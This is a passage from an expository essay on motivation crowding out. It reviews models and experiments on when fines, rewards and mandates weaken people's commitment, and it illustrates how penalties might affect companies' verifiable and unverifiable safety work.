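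A reward or a fine makes it harder to earn others' good opinion, which is overjustification from the observer's point of view. Outsiders may conclude that a company's managers care about safety if it publishes its safety tests when nothing obliges it to, but if it publishes them under threat of a fine, they learn mainly that its managers want to avoid the fine.

Bénabou and Tirole turned the idea into a model. Each person has some concern for the cause, some appetite for money, and a wish to look public-spirited. Others see what the person does and know what incentive is on offer, but they can't see the motives, so they have to guess how much of the behaviour to put down to character. If concern for the cause and appetite for money are unrelated in the population, the share that observers credit to character is:

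credit = 1 / (1 + *y*² × *M* / *C*)

Here *y* is the size of the incentive, *M* is the variance of people's desire for money, and *C* is the variance of their concern for the cause. Without an incentive, *y* is zero and the credit is 1, so observers attribute the whole difference between a generous person and a mean one to character. If *M* and *C* are equal, an incentive of 1 halves the credit and an incentive of 2 cuts it to a fifth. The formula also covers penalties, because a fine for failing to contribute gives people the same incentive as a reward for contributing.

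The incentive still has its ordinary effect, so contributions fall only if the lost credit outweighs it. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's numerical examples, the average contribution without any incentive is 48, of which 44 comes from the wish to look good. An incentive of 7 adds 21 through its ordinary effect and takes away 29 through lost credit, which leaves about 40. A very small incentive does slightly better than none, but contributions then fall and don't return to 48 until the incentive reaches almost 13. If people cared less than half as much about their image, contributions would rise with the incentive throughout. The model therefore implies that incentives can backfire over a middle range, among people who care a great deal about what others think of them, but not that they usually do.

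The incentive also changes who contributes, attracting people who like money and repelling some who were contributing to show that they cared. Bénabou and Tirole note that William Upton found this pattern among American blood donors in 1973. Payment brought in new donors, but people who had been giving regularly without pay gave less.

They also describe an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Some got no payment, some got about $7, and some got the same sum with the option of passing it on to a cancer charity. These are the shares who agreed:

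| | No payment | Payment | Payment, with the charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

Payment seems to have put women off, and the chance to give the money away reversed the effect. That recovery is hard to explain without some concern for appearances, since the women in the third group could have kept the money. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that seeming caring, to themselves as well as to others, matters more to women than to men. If so, the model predicts that women will give more than men without payment and react worse to being paid.

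But the experiment didn't measure how much each person cared about their image, so this is an explanation after the fact. The groups were also small. If they were roughly equal in size, each had about 40 women, and the drop from 52 to 30 percent was a difference of about nine people. The payment made no significant difference for men.

Losing credit for good behavior should matter little when nobody is watching, or when people don't know there is an incentive. It should also matter less when people can go beyond what the penalty requires. A company that must run ten safety tests can still impress outsiders by running thirty. And it may not matter at all when nearly everyone behaves well. In a country where almost everybody pays their taxes, paying earns no admiration, but evading is a disgrace. A penalty that gets some of the remaining evaders to pay makes the rest look worse, so the fear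 of disgrace grows. Bénabou and Tirole find that legal and social sanctions reinforce each other in such cases. The two kinds of sanction tend to work against each other when people contribute mainly to stand out.

### Losing track of one's own reasons

People also judge themselves by what they do. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1970s that we often work out our own attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at our behaviour and the circumstances. Someone who has given blood for years concludes that she's the kind of person who gives blood. If she was paid each time, she may conclude that she did it for the money and see no reason to continue when the payments stop.

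Bénabou and Tirole's formula applies unchanged when the observer is the same person at a later date, who remembers what she did better than why she did it. Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of self-image. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, participants could avoid finding out how their decisions would affect someone else. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then acted selfishly. They had nothing to gain from ignorance except a clearer conscience. In an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, respondents put environmental performance near the top of what they wanted from a car and social status near the bottom. When they had to guess what their neighbours really wanted, they reversed the order.

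If people lose track of their reasons in this way, their behaviour should fall below its starting level once the incentive ends. Deci found this with his puzzle, and Lepper found it with the nursery-school children. Losing track of their reasons would also explain why a surprise certificate didn't reduce the children's later drawing, because a child who didn't know about the certificate while drawing can't have been drawing to get it.

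If people mistake small fines for prices, the remedy is a fine too heavy to be mistaken for one. But the theory implies that a heavy fine also gives people a more convincing explanation of their own good behaviour. George Akerlof and William Dickens suggested in 1982 that stiffer penalties could undermine people's "internal justification" for obeying the law. Someone who faces a small, easily forgotten penalty may think that she obeys because she's honest. So the penalty that works best while it is in force might leave people with the least commitment to obeying once it is removed.

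This is harder to test for duties than for puzzles and drawing. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) ran two laboratory experiments in which groups used rewards and punishments to get members to cooperate. Cooperation dropped significantly when the rewards and punishments ended. The drop alone does not prove crowding out, because cooperation should fall when any effective incentive ends. Crowding out means that people end up cooperating less than they would have without the incentive. It is more telling that a moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the incentives did, and that its effect was more likely to last.

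Chen and colleagues also found that trust in others' cooperation accounted for the link between sanctions and later behaviour. This suggests that their participants stopped cooperating because they had lost faith in each other, and their view of their own motives may have had little to do with it. Any experiment on group cooperation will have trouble separating these explanations, because a participant who stops cooperating may have lost trust in others, their own reason to cooperate, or both. The early experiments avoid this problem, since a child drawing alone has no need to know whether other children are drawing, but they concern enjoyment, while experiments on cooperation concern duty.

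People with firm, well-rehearsed reasons for what they do should be the least likely to attribute it to a penalty. An engineer who has argued for years that her company ought to test its products, and has sometimes lost the argument, is unlikely to decide that she argued only because she feared a fine introduced last spring. A new recruit who has never known the company without the fine has much less evidence about her own motives. If that is right, a penalty could do its damage slowly, as new staff replace old, and an hour-long experiment would miss most of it.

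### Resenting control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) showed that some people respond badly to a required minimum even when they would have given more without it. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who got two points for each one given. A selfish agent would give nothing, while an agent who wanted equal payoffs would give 40, leaving each with 80, and many did. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum, which was 10 points in the version Sliwka analyses.

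Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum. A principal who thinks only of material incentives would not expect this, since the minimum guarantees something from selfish agents and still lets generous ones give 40. This response is called control aversion, and here it was strong enough that average giving was lower with the minimum than without it.

Falk and Kosfeld's explanation is that agents dislike being distrusted. Sliwka objects that the experiment was anonymous. A principal who imposed a minimum knew nothing about her own agent, so she could only have distrusted the participants in general. Agents may therefore have inferred from the minimum that most people in the room were probably selfish, and adjusted their own generosity to match. On that reading, the best-known experiment on control aversion shows how people respond to information about others. Both explanations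 predict that a minimum would do less harm if it came from somebody with no opinion of the participants, such as the organisers of a session.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner's *Hidden costs of control* (2012) repeated the experiment four times. It largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found them usually too small to outweigh the benefits. An atlas of replications, FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as mixed. That is fair, because the reaction is real but the original study seems to have overstated its importance.

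The largest recent study of control aversion is a survey, so respondents could object to a rule without consequences. Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 3,306 Germans in April 2022 for *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026). They asked about five changes to respondents' lives that would reduce carbon emissions, such as eating less meat or not driving in city centres. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with making each change themselves if the government strongly recommended it, and how far they agreed if the government required it and checked compliance. Most of them also answered similar questions about Covid measures.

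Agreement with every climate measure fell when the government enforced it. Sixty-three percent agreed with a 21°C limit on living-room temperature if it was voluntary, and 25 percent if it was compulsory. The share who didn't agree at all rose from 11 to 43 percent. Respondents who described themselves as altruistic agreed more with the voluntary measures, and their agreement fell more under enforcement. Crowding out would produce this pattern, because an entirely selfish person has no moral motive to lose. The average drop was about 1.5 times as large for the climate measures as for the Covid ones.

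For most of the measures, people who believed that the measure worked were less averse to enforcement. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits were effective, agreement was higher when the government enforced them. Limits on meat and heating were the exception, as enforcement met the same resistance however effective people thought they were, perhaps because they intrude on people's homes and bodies. For all five climate measures, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that enforcement restricted one's freedom, although no more than 48 percent felt this about any measure. This feeling was least common for a ban on short-haul flights. Schmelz and Bowles think that Germany's decent train connections may be the reason, because people with a good alternative give up less.

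These are correlations, as Schmelz and Bowles acknowledge. A keen driver's dislike of car bans may lead him to decide that they don't work. So a government might not remove the resistance by persuading people that a rule is effective, although it would be sensible to try.

Schmelz and Bowles also tested the reply that penalties reassure and condemn. Some respondents read a version of the questions that stressed the punishment of free-riders, which ought to appeal to conditional cooperators. Others read one that presented a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty, so that a ban would affirm society's values. Neither version made any real difference to agreement or reduced the aversion to enforcement. That counts against the reply, but reading a few lines in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for seeing the police catch somebody, and penalties may reassure people only through experience.

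The survey measures how people feel about doing something, which Schmelz and Bowles distinguish from whether people would obey. Most of those who disliked the heating limit would presumably turn the thermostat down if an inspector might call. The researchers defend their method by noting that, in earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures predicted how many people later got vaccinated and used the tracing app. This supports the answers about voluntary measures but is little evidence for or against the disputed answers about enforced ones.

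The drop in agreement may also have less worrying explanations. Someone who is happy to keep the living room at 21°C most of the time, but wants to turn the heating up when a grandmother visits, will agree with a recommendation and object to a rule. She objects to losing flexibility and may care about the climate as much as ever. Also, 43 percent of respondents gave the voluntary heating limit the highest possible score, so they could not have given an enforced limit a higher one. Together with the replications of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the survey shows that resentment of control is widespread, but not how often people act on it.

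The resentment can still have consequences when people are sure to obey. Schmelz and Bowles point out that in a democracy a rule lasts only as long as enough people will vote for it, and that anger at one rule can spread. Hostility to mask and vaccine mandates seems to have grown to include health workers, and later governments and scientists generally.

They don't conclude that governments should give up mandates. They imagine a city that bans all cars from its centre except electric ones. The ban makes some people less keen to drive an electric car for the climate's sake, but it also makes a petrol car less useful. As more people buy electric cars, charging stations multiply and prices fall. If the crowding out is moderate, sales pass a point after which electric cars keep spreading without the ban, and the city can lift it. If it is severe, there is no such point and the ban has to be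 permanent. What happens after a penalty ends depends on both people's motives and what they built or bought while it was in force.

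## A model of when a penalty backfires

The total effect of a penalty is its deterrent effect plus its effect on commitment. Whatever leads a penalty to weaken commitment, it backfires when the loss of commitment is larger than the deterrence.

### Two kinds of loss

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes divide a penalty's effect on commitment into two parts. A categorical loss comes from having any penalty at all, and is the same whatever the penalty's size. This happens if the mere existence of a fine leads managers to see safety as a business matter. A marginal loss grows with the size of the penalty. The credit a company loses for its good conduct is mostly a marginal loss.

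Suppose a company voluntarily does 10 units of safety work. Any penalty for neglecting this work, however small, weakens commitment enough to remove 4 units. Each unit of penalty, *s*, removes another 0.5 but deters enough neglect to add 2. The company then does:

work = 10 − 4 − 0.5*s* + 2*s* = 6 + 1.5*s*

A penalty of 1 reduces the work to 7.5 units. A penalty of about 2.67 brings it back to 10, and a penalty of 4 raises it to 12. A regulator who sees the rise from 10 to 12 can correctly conclude that the penalty worked, but can't infer that it did commitment no harm, because the same penalty would have raised the work to 18 units if commitment had stayed intact. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this inference a common mistake in reading experiments, since many experiments don't establish what people would have done if the incentive had not changed their motives.

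Crowding out is partial when a penalty increases work, but by less than deterrence alone would have. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call it "strong" when people do less with the penalty than they did without it. In the example, it is strong for any penalty below 2.67 and partial above that. If the marginal loss were 2.5 units of voluntary work per unit of penalty instead of 0.5, raising the penalty would reduce total work until the commitment ran out, at a penalty of 2.4. Beyond that, raising the penalty would increase work, and a penalty of 5 would restore the original 10 units through deterrence alone.

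Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both losses from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala. The experimenters asked 192 German students to contribute to a common pot. In two of the three conditions, the largest contributor won a bonus of 12 or 60. A selfish player would have contributed 25 units without a bonus, 30 with the low one and 50 with the high one. The students contributed 37, 38 and 53. The high bonus raised contributions by 43 percent, but the amount students gave beyond the selfish level fell from 12 units to 3.

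Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated that the mere existence of a bonus removed 21 percent of this extra giving, and that each further unit of bonus had 26 percent less effect than it would have had on selfish players. They got these figures by drawing a straight line through the results for the two bonuses and extending it back to zero. A curve would have divided the loss differently between the two effects, so the split is uncertain, but the fall from 12 to 3 doesn't depend on how the loss is divided.

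The categorical effect can also be positive. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game about sharing a natural resource, and they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. When they faced a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine made almost no difference. The fine apparently crowded in commitment by reminding the villagers that the resource belonged to everyone.

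### Work that inspectors can't see

A penalty can deter only neglect that an inspector can detect. Inspectors can check whether a company ran a required test and filed the results, but they can't easily check whether its engineers followed up an odd result that no rule mentioned. A loss of commitment can affect both the first, verifiable kind of conduct and the second, unverifiable kind.

Suppose the company also does 10 units of unverifiable safety work. The penalty doesn't deter the company from cutting this work, so the loss of commitment has its full effect and the work falls to 6 − 0.5*s*. The last column below shows how much work of both kinds the company does if the government later withdraws the penalty and the lost commitment doesn't return.

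| Penalty | Verifiable work | Unverifiable work | Total | Total after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 13 | 11 |
| 2.67 | 10 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

At a penalty of 4, inspectors record 20 percent more safety work, so the penalty looks successful, but the company's total safety work has fallen by 20 percent. The total doesn't recover until the penalty reaches 8, when nine-tenths of the work is the kind inspectors can see.

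A penalty has a very different effect on a company with little commitment. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's equations, both losses are proportional to the commitment people start with. Here, a company loses 40 percent of that commitment if there is any penalty, plus 5 percent for each unit of the penalty. A careless company that voluntarily does only 2 units of each kind of work therefore loses little, and a penalty of 4 raises its total from 4 units to 9.6. The same penalty lowers the committed company's total by 4 units. In an industry made up of companies like these two, a penalty of 4 increases total safety work if more than about 42 percent of the companies are careless.

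Unverifiable work can suffer even when nobody's motives change. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills that the tests measure and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. They may care about creative thinking as much as ever, but each hour they spend on it now costs them money.

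Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because work is enjoyable up to a point, and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks. They apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care and helpful advice the builder provides. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the builder works harder but puts all the effort into speed, and a job done without any care is worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price with no bonus. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the usual argument that bonuses make a worker's income uncertain.

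The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable one is stronger. A company that builds a laboratory for the tests a regulator requires may find it cheaper to run others. Employers can reduce the competition by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, with strong incentives only for the measurable ones.

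A fall in unverifiable work is therefore weak evidence of crowding out, since a busy safety team could cause it by moving hours to the work that inspectors check. If the team is only short of time, hiring more staff or ending the penalty should restore the neglected work. If the staff care less, hiring will help less, and the work may not return even after the penalty ends.

### When the penalty ends

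A penalty may dampen commitment only while it is in force, or it may change what people care about. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own diet. While living in Italy, they ate far more pasta than they had at home. If they went back to their old diet on returning to Bogotá or Santa Fe, their taste for pasta depended on being in Italy. If they kept eating pasta, living in Italy had changed their taste.

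If the loss of commitment in the example is temporary, the company returns to 20 units when the penalty ends. If it is permanent, the company does the least after the heaviest penalty. A penalty of 12 would eliminate commitment and raise the total to 24 through deterrence alone, a gain of 4 units a year. Once the penalty ended, the company would do nothing, a loss of 20 units a year, so one year without the penalty would cancel five years of gains. This is the worst case, because the company might keep up good habits or keep using facilities it had built.

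Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*, model a permanent loss that works through upbringing. Civic-minded people always contribute to a public good and earn admiration for it. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a subsidy for contributing reduces that admiration, so parents have less reason to raise civic-minded children. But the subsidy also reduces what civic-minded people sacrifice compared with free-riders, and in the model this effect is always larger. The loss can weaken the subsidy's effect but never reverse it. However, everyone who contributes in the model receives the subsidy, so the model leaves out the unverifiable conduct that causes most of the damage in the example above.

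### Why half-hearted enforcement can do worst

The loss in the example begins with the first unit of penalty, while deterrence builds up gradually, so a small penalty is worse than none. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *More Order with Less Law*, but there the harm comes from a moderate chance of punishment.

In their game, a buyer decides whether to enter a contract, and a seller then decides whether to honor it. If the buyer stays out, each gets 50 cents. If the seller honors the contract, each gets 150 cents. If the seller breaks it, a court intervenes with some probability. If the court intervenes, the buyer still gets 150 cents and the seller, who pays the legal costs, gets 120. Otherwise the buyer gets 20 cents and the seller gets 250.

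Bohnet and colleagues ran the game with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, using three probabilities of intervention. The table shows the average payoffs when the seller breaks the contract, together with the number of contracts sellers kept in the first three rounds, in the groups where people changed partners every round.

| Chance that the court intervenes | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Contracts kept |
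|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 cents | 237 cents | 21 of 41 |
| 50% | 85 cents | 185 cents | 25 of 78 |
| 90% | 137 cents | 133 cents | 36 of 42 |

When the chance of punishment is 90 percent, even a selfish seller keeps the contract, because breaking it earns him less on average than the 150 cents he gets for keeping it. At 10 percent, a buyer who expects to be cheated does better to stay out, so she enters only if she trusts the seller, and only honest sellers get contracts. At 50 percent, she does better to enter whatever she thinks of the seller, because even a dishonest one leaves her with 85 cents on average, compared with 50 for staying out. Dishonest sellers then earn more than honest ones. Bohnet and colleagues assume that traits spread when the people who have them earn more, so in their model moderate enforcement eventually eliminates honest people, while weak enforcement eliminates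 dishonest ones. With the payoffs in the experiment, the moderate range runs from a 23 percent to a 77 percent chance of punishment.

The reasoning assumes that buyers can tell which sellers are honest. Bohnet and colleagues show that their result still holds if buyers have only a rough indication of this, but not if the indication is too unreliable. When buyers can't identify honest sellers, weak enforcement rewards dishonest sellers as well as honest ones.

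After the third round, every group played six more rounds with a 10 percent chance of punishment. In the groups whose members changed partners every round, the share of contracts that sellers kept rose from 41 percent in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth. Thirty-three of the 69 sellers in these groups switched from cheating to honesty and never went back. They were apparently not protecting a reputation, because the share of contracts kept was highest in the last round, when a reputation was worthless. In one other group, the same pairs played together throughout. Every seller there kept the contract in the eighth round, and no buyer entered one in the ninth.

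However, the experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears from these figures. Participants were anonymous and learned only how many contracts the whole group had kept. Buyers therefore couldn't pick out honest sellers, so the model's mechanism for rewarding honesty could not have operated. The lasting effect of the early rounds also appeared at only one university. At Berkeley, as predicted, sellers who had started under weak enforcement later kept more of their contracts (82 percent) than those who had started under moderate enforcement (32 percent). At Harvard the order was reversed, with 65 percent kept after weak enforcement and 88 percent after moderate. Bohnet and colleagues do find, in a statistical analysis that pools the groups, that a history of weak enforcement makes sellers more honest. But their measure of history rises in every later round for every group, so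 it may partly reflect people becoming more cooperative with practice.

Weak enforcement also produced less order than the paper's title suggests. Even in the ninth round, only 26 of the 69 possible partnerships (38 percent) ended in a kept contract, because half the buyers stayed out. Under strong enforcement in the opening rounds, 86 percent of possible partnerships did.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, found that stronger enforcement can also make trust more useful. They had employers and workers trade over 15 periods, and made some employers more trusting at the start by showing them examples of hard-working participants from earlier sessions. When employers could neither commit to the wage they had promised nor track a worker's record, trust made no difference. When they could do both, trusting employers offered high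 wages to workers with good records, and both sides gained. Better enforcement without trust achieved little. Binding wages and work records made it easier to find reliable partners, whereas the moderate enforcement in Bohnet and colleagues' model removed the reason to look for them. The wage commitment bound employers but left workers free to choose any level of effort, so the experiment doesn't show that fining workers would have had the same benefit.

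### When crowding out calls for a heavier penalty

Even if penalties weaken commitment, a government should not necessarily use them less, as Hwang and Bowles (2014) show in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*. They compare a naive planner, who assumes that incentives don't affect motives, with a sophisticated one, who knows about crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain the idea with the example of a doctor who learns that a treatment is weaker than he thought, and who might either abandon it or prescribe a larger dose.

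Suppose a government wants the company in the example to do 12 units of verifiable work. A naive planner expects a penalty of *s* to yield 10 + 2*s* units, so it sets a penalty of 1 and gets only 7.5. A sophisticated planner sets a penalty of 4 and gets 12. Now suppose the government instead wants the largest net benefit, where each unit of work is worth 1 and running the penalty costs *s*²/4. The naive planner sets a penalty of 4, expecting a net benefit of 14 and getting 8. The best nonzero penalty is 3, which yields 10.5 units at a cost of 2.25, for a net benefit of 8.25. The company would do 10 units without any penalty, so the sophisticated planner doesn't use one.

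In Hwang and Bowles's model, the planner raises the incentive until the extra contribution it brings in equals the extra contribution needed to justify its cost. Crowding out lowers contributions, so it matters how the value of an extra unit changes as the total falls. If the net benefit of contributions is concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a shortfall makes the next unit more valuable, and a smaller response is enough to justify a stronger incentive.

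Their conditions for a small amount of crowding out to increase the best incentive are as follows:

- For a categorical loss, a fall in contributions must reduce the response needed to justify the incentive by more than it reduces the actual response.
- For a marginal loss, this difference must be greater than 1 divided by the naive planner's incentive, per unit of lost contribution, because a marginal loss also makes the incentive itself less effective. If the naive planner's incentive is 4, the difference must exceed 0.25, and if it is 0.5, the difference must exceed 2.

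Any case that meets the condition for a marginal loss therefore also meets the condition for a categorical loss. Both conditions apply only to small losses. If the loss is large enough, the sophisticated planner abandons the incentive. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this happens when the incentive's mere existence removes about 57 percent of people's initial commitment.

Hwang and Bowles also assume that people are alike, that they contribute too little without an incentive, and that the cost of administering the incentive rises at an increasing rate. The model covers both taxes and subsidies, though they add that a tax may crowd out more by giving a worse impression of whoever imposes it. If the planner can also promote contributions without crowding anything out, such as by publicizing civic duty, the case for a heavier incentive is weaker. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that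 such efforts achieve most where incentives are little used, so a society could settle into relying heavily on either incentives or civic spirit.

The model contains no unverifiable conduct, and adding it can overturn the result. Suppose safety depends on whichever of the two kinds of work the company does less of, because a well-documented test is useless if nobody follows up its findings. Under any penalty, the company does less of the unverifiable work, at 6 − 0.5*s*. Safety falls from 10 to below 6 as soon as the government introduces a penalty, and keeps falling as the penalty rises. As with the builder, it is best to have no penalty, however concave the benefit. But if extra verifiable work can make up for missing unverifiable work, heavy penalties may still be worthwhile.

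### Quantities nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the numbers in the example for a company or a state. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's survey covers more than 26,000 people in 36 countries, but only in experimental games. The economists could calculate what a selfish player would do in such a game and compare it with what people did. Researchers can't do this calculation for a real company because they know its costs and chances of getting caught only roughly.

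A study of how companies respond to larger fines would at best find the combined effect, which in the example is 1.5 units of work per unit of penalty. Deterrence of 1.5 with no loss of commitment would produce that figure, and so would deterrence of 3 with a loss of 1.5. To estimate the categorical loss, researchers would need to know how much work companies did before any penalty existed, but governments often start collecting such records only when they start inspecting.

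The amount of unverifiable work is harder still to estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the company in the example did no unverifiable work, its total would recover at a penalty of 2.67. If it did 5 units at the start, the penalty would have to reach 4.8, and if it did 20, 15. It is also unknown how much lost commitment returns after a penalty ends.

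## How often crowding out happens, and under what conditions

Nobody has measured how far a fine weakens commitment inside a company, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on individuals. Several teams have averaged the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. The averages look contradictory, partly because some teams measured what people did after an incentive ended and others measured what they did while it lasted.

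### Pooling the experiments

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of rewards. Like Edward Deci's earlier puzzle experiments, which helped to start this research, it mainly measured how much people went on doing a task when they were free to stop. A reward for working on the task lowered this measure by 0.40 standard deviations, which puts the average rewarded participant below about two-thirds of the unrewarded ones. A reward for finishing the task lowered it by 0.36, and a reward for doing it well by 0.28. Praise raised it. People's stated interest in the task fell much less, by 0.15 to 0.17 for the first two kinds of reward, so some of them may have stopped because they felt they had done enough.

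Other psychologists disputed the result. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in 1994, from much of the same literature, that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, a reply to Deci and colleagues, reports that rewards in general do no harm, and that people who received a reward for a dull task later chose to do more of it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. People have no interest to lose in a dull task, so an average that includes dull tasks will hide a loss of interest in the interesting ones.

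Neither side studied penalties. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) covers them, using 187 comparisons from 76 papers on social dilemmas. Punishing people who didn't cooperate raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations, and rewarding people who did raised it by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. The average participant in games with punishment cooperated more than about three-quarters of participants in games without it. Cooperation was lower with punishment in only 18 of the 154 comparisons that tested it, and three of those come from Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution experiments.

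This is good evidence that penalties rarely backfire outright in such games, at least while they are in force. It is of little use for judging partial crowding out, because Balliet and colleagues compared people who faced a penalty with people who didn't, rather than with what selfish players would have done under the same penalty. They also left out games in which one player simply has power over another, such as Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, and control aversion shows up most clearly in those games.

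Economists' experiments on paying people to perform show a much smaller effect on average. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 papers, on outcomes ranging from school grades to blood donation. They converted the estimates to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.046. On the same scale, the effect of punishment in the social dilemmas is roughly 0.33.

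Even 0.046 is probably too high. Researchers and journals prefer results that are statistically significant and plausible, and most economists expect money to work. One of the team's methods implies that a significant positive estimate was nearly three times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. Correcting for this lowered the average to about 0.02. In field experiments, the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero, whatever the size of the reward or the kind of task. In laboratory experiments, it was about 0.07.

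An average near zero could mean that money motivated people and crowded out their other motives in about equal measure, or that it made little difference to anything. Crowding out should do most harm on appealing tasks, where people have some interest to lose, but the raw average effect is 0.069 for appealing tasks and 0.025 for unappealing ones. That makes the first explanation less likely, although the coders had to guess which tasks people would find appealing. Cala and colleagues suggest that rewards may distract people from their work, or that experimenters measure performance too crudely to detect a change. Their result counts against incentives doing either much good or much harm, but few of these experiments tested anything like a fine large enough to threaten a business.

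*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of 40 years of research, reports that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Incentives and intrinsic motivation were not necessarily in conflict. The distinction between quantity and quality roughly matches the one between verifiable and unverifiable work, since quantity is usually easier to inspect.

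### What people say and what they do

The IZA World of Labor review of prosocial incentives attributes part of the disagreement to method. Studies that find crowding out mostly ask people what they would do, or observe people who know they are in a study. Studies of actual behaviour, in which people don't know they are being studied, mostly find that incentives work. In several countries, offering T-shirts, gift cards and time off work increased blood donations without attracting more unsuitable donors. Survey respondents may say that money would put them off because they think a decent person should say so, but still accept a reward when it is offered.

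At American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio, part of the increase in donations at drives that offered rewards came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive. Counting only the drives with rewards would therefore have overestimated the benefit. A regulator would similarly overestimate the benefit of its testing rules if it counted only the tests it required.

In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) offered a random group of people in Sweden money for a first dose of a Covid vaccine, then followed everyone in the study through official vaccination records. The offer did no detectable harm to later vaccination, or to people's morals, trust or belief that the vaccine was safe.

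Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, ran an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults and reached the opposite conclusion. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when the researchers asked them to consider being paid. Thinking about payment also lowered their view of the vaccine's safety by 9 percentage points and their sense of vaccination as a service to others by 10.

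The Swedish study is better evidence about what a payment scheme does, because it offered real money and recorded real vaccinations. The one-in-seven figure also isn't the net effect of an offer, because it leaves out people who would have the vaccine only if someone paid them. But Huynh and colleagues studied people who were already doubtful, and the harm was concentrated among those with the least trust in the vaccine, along with men and members of ethnic minorities. A doubtful person may well wonder why anyone needs to pay people to take something safe. That would be a reaction to information, like the one that may explain the Haifa result, and it could put off people who had no commitment to lose.

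Environmental economists have long worried that if a government pays farmers to leave trees standing and then runs out of money, the farmers will be keener to cut the trees down than they were before. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who depend on natural resources for a living made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. The payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people conserved no less on average than if they had never been paid. Payments worked better where local people benefited from conservation than where outsiders did, but stopping them did no lasting harm in either case.

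These participants were the right people to study, but they were playing a game in which each made about 15 decisions. A farmer's attitude to a forest may change over several years in ways that an afternoon's play can't reproduce. Vorlaufer and colleagues also question whether the experiments measure crowding out properly and how far the results apply elsewhere.

### People who were already doing more

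Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money and let them donate some of it to a public good. Everyone played twice in random order, once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward grew with the donation only up to a threshold.

Suppose the reward stops growing at 10 units, and someone gives 15 when there is no reward. She would receive the same reward for giving 10 or 15, so it offers her no material reason to change the last five units. If her generosity is separate from the incentive, she should still give at least 15. But people who gave more than the threshold without a reward gave 13 percent less, on average, when there was one. The drop was largest among the most generous, who also tended to be wealthier and better educated.

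Some of the 13 percent may result from how the group was selected. People qualified by giving a lot in the game without a reward, and some of them probably gave more than they usually would. Lancker and colleagues answer that selection should produce a drop whichever game came first, but they found a pronounced drop only when the game with the reward came second. This order effect is stronger evidence than the 13 percent. It suggests that a reward reduces giving more among people who have already been giving without one than among people who are offered it from the start.

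They use the same argument to rule out anchoring, in which people take the threshold as a suggested amount, but it is less convincing here. Someone who saw the threshold in the first game could have kept it in mind during the second and donated about the same amount in both, while someone who first saw it in the second game would have cut back to it. The experiment may therefore show people adjusting to a standard rather than losing their generosity. The consequences for a rule-maker are similar, because either way a company that was doing more than the required minimum might cut back to it.

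The Senegalese result is compatible with the conservation experiments, because an average over all participants includes many who would have given little or nothing and can hide a loss among the most generous. The result also fits the laboratory contracts in which payment for breach reduced performance only among considerate people. Prior commitment is the condition for crowding out with the most support across different kinds of study.

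### The size of the incentive and the reasons for it

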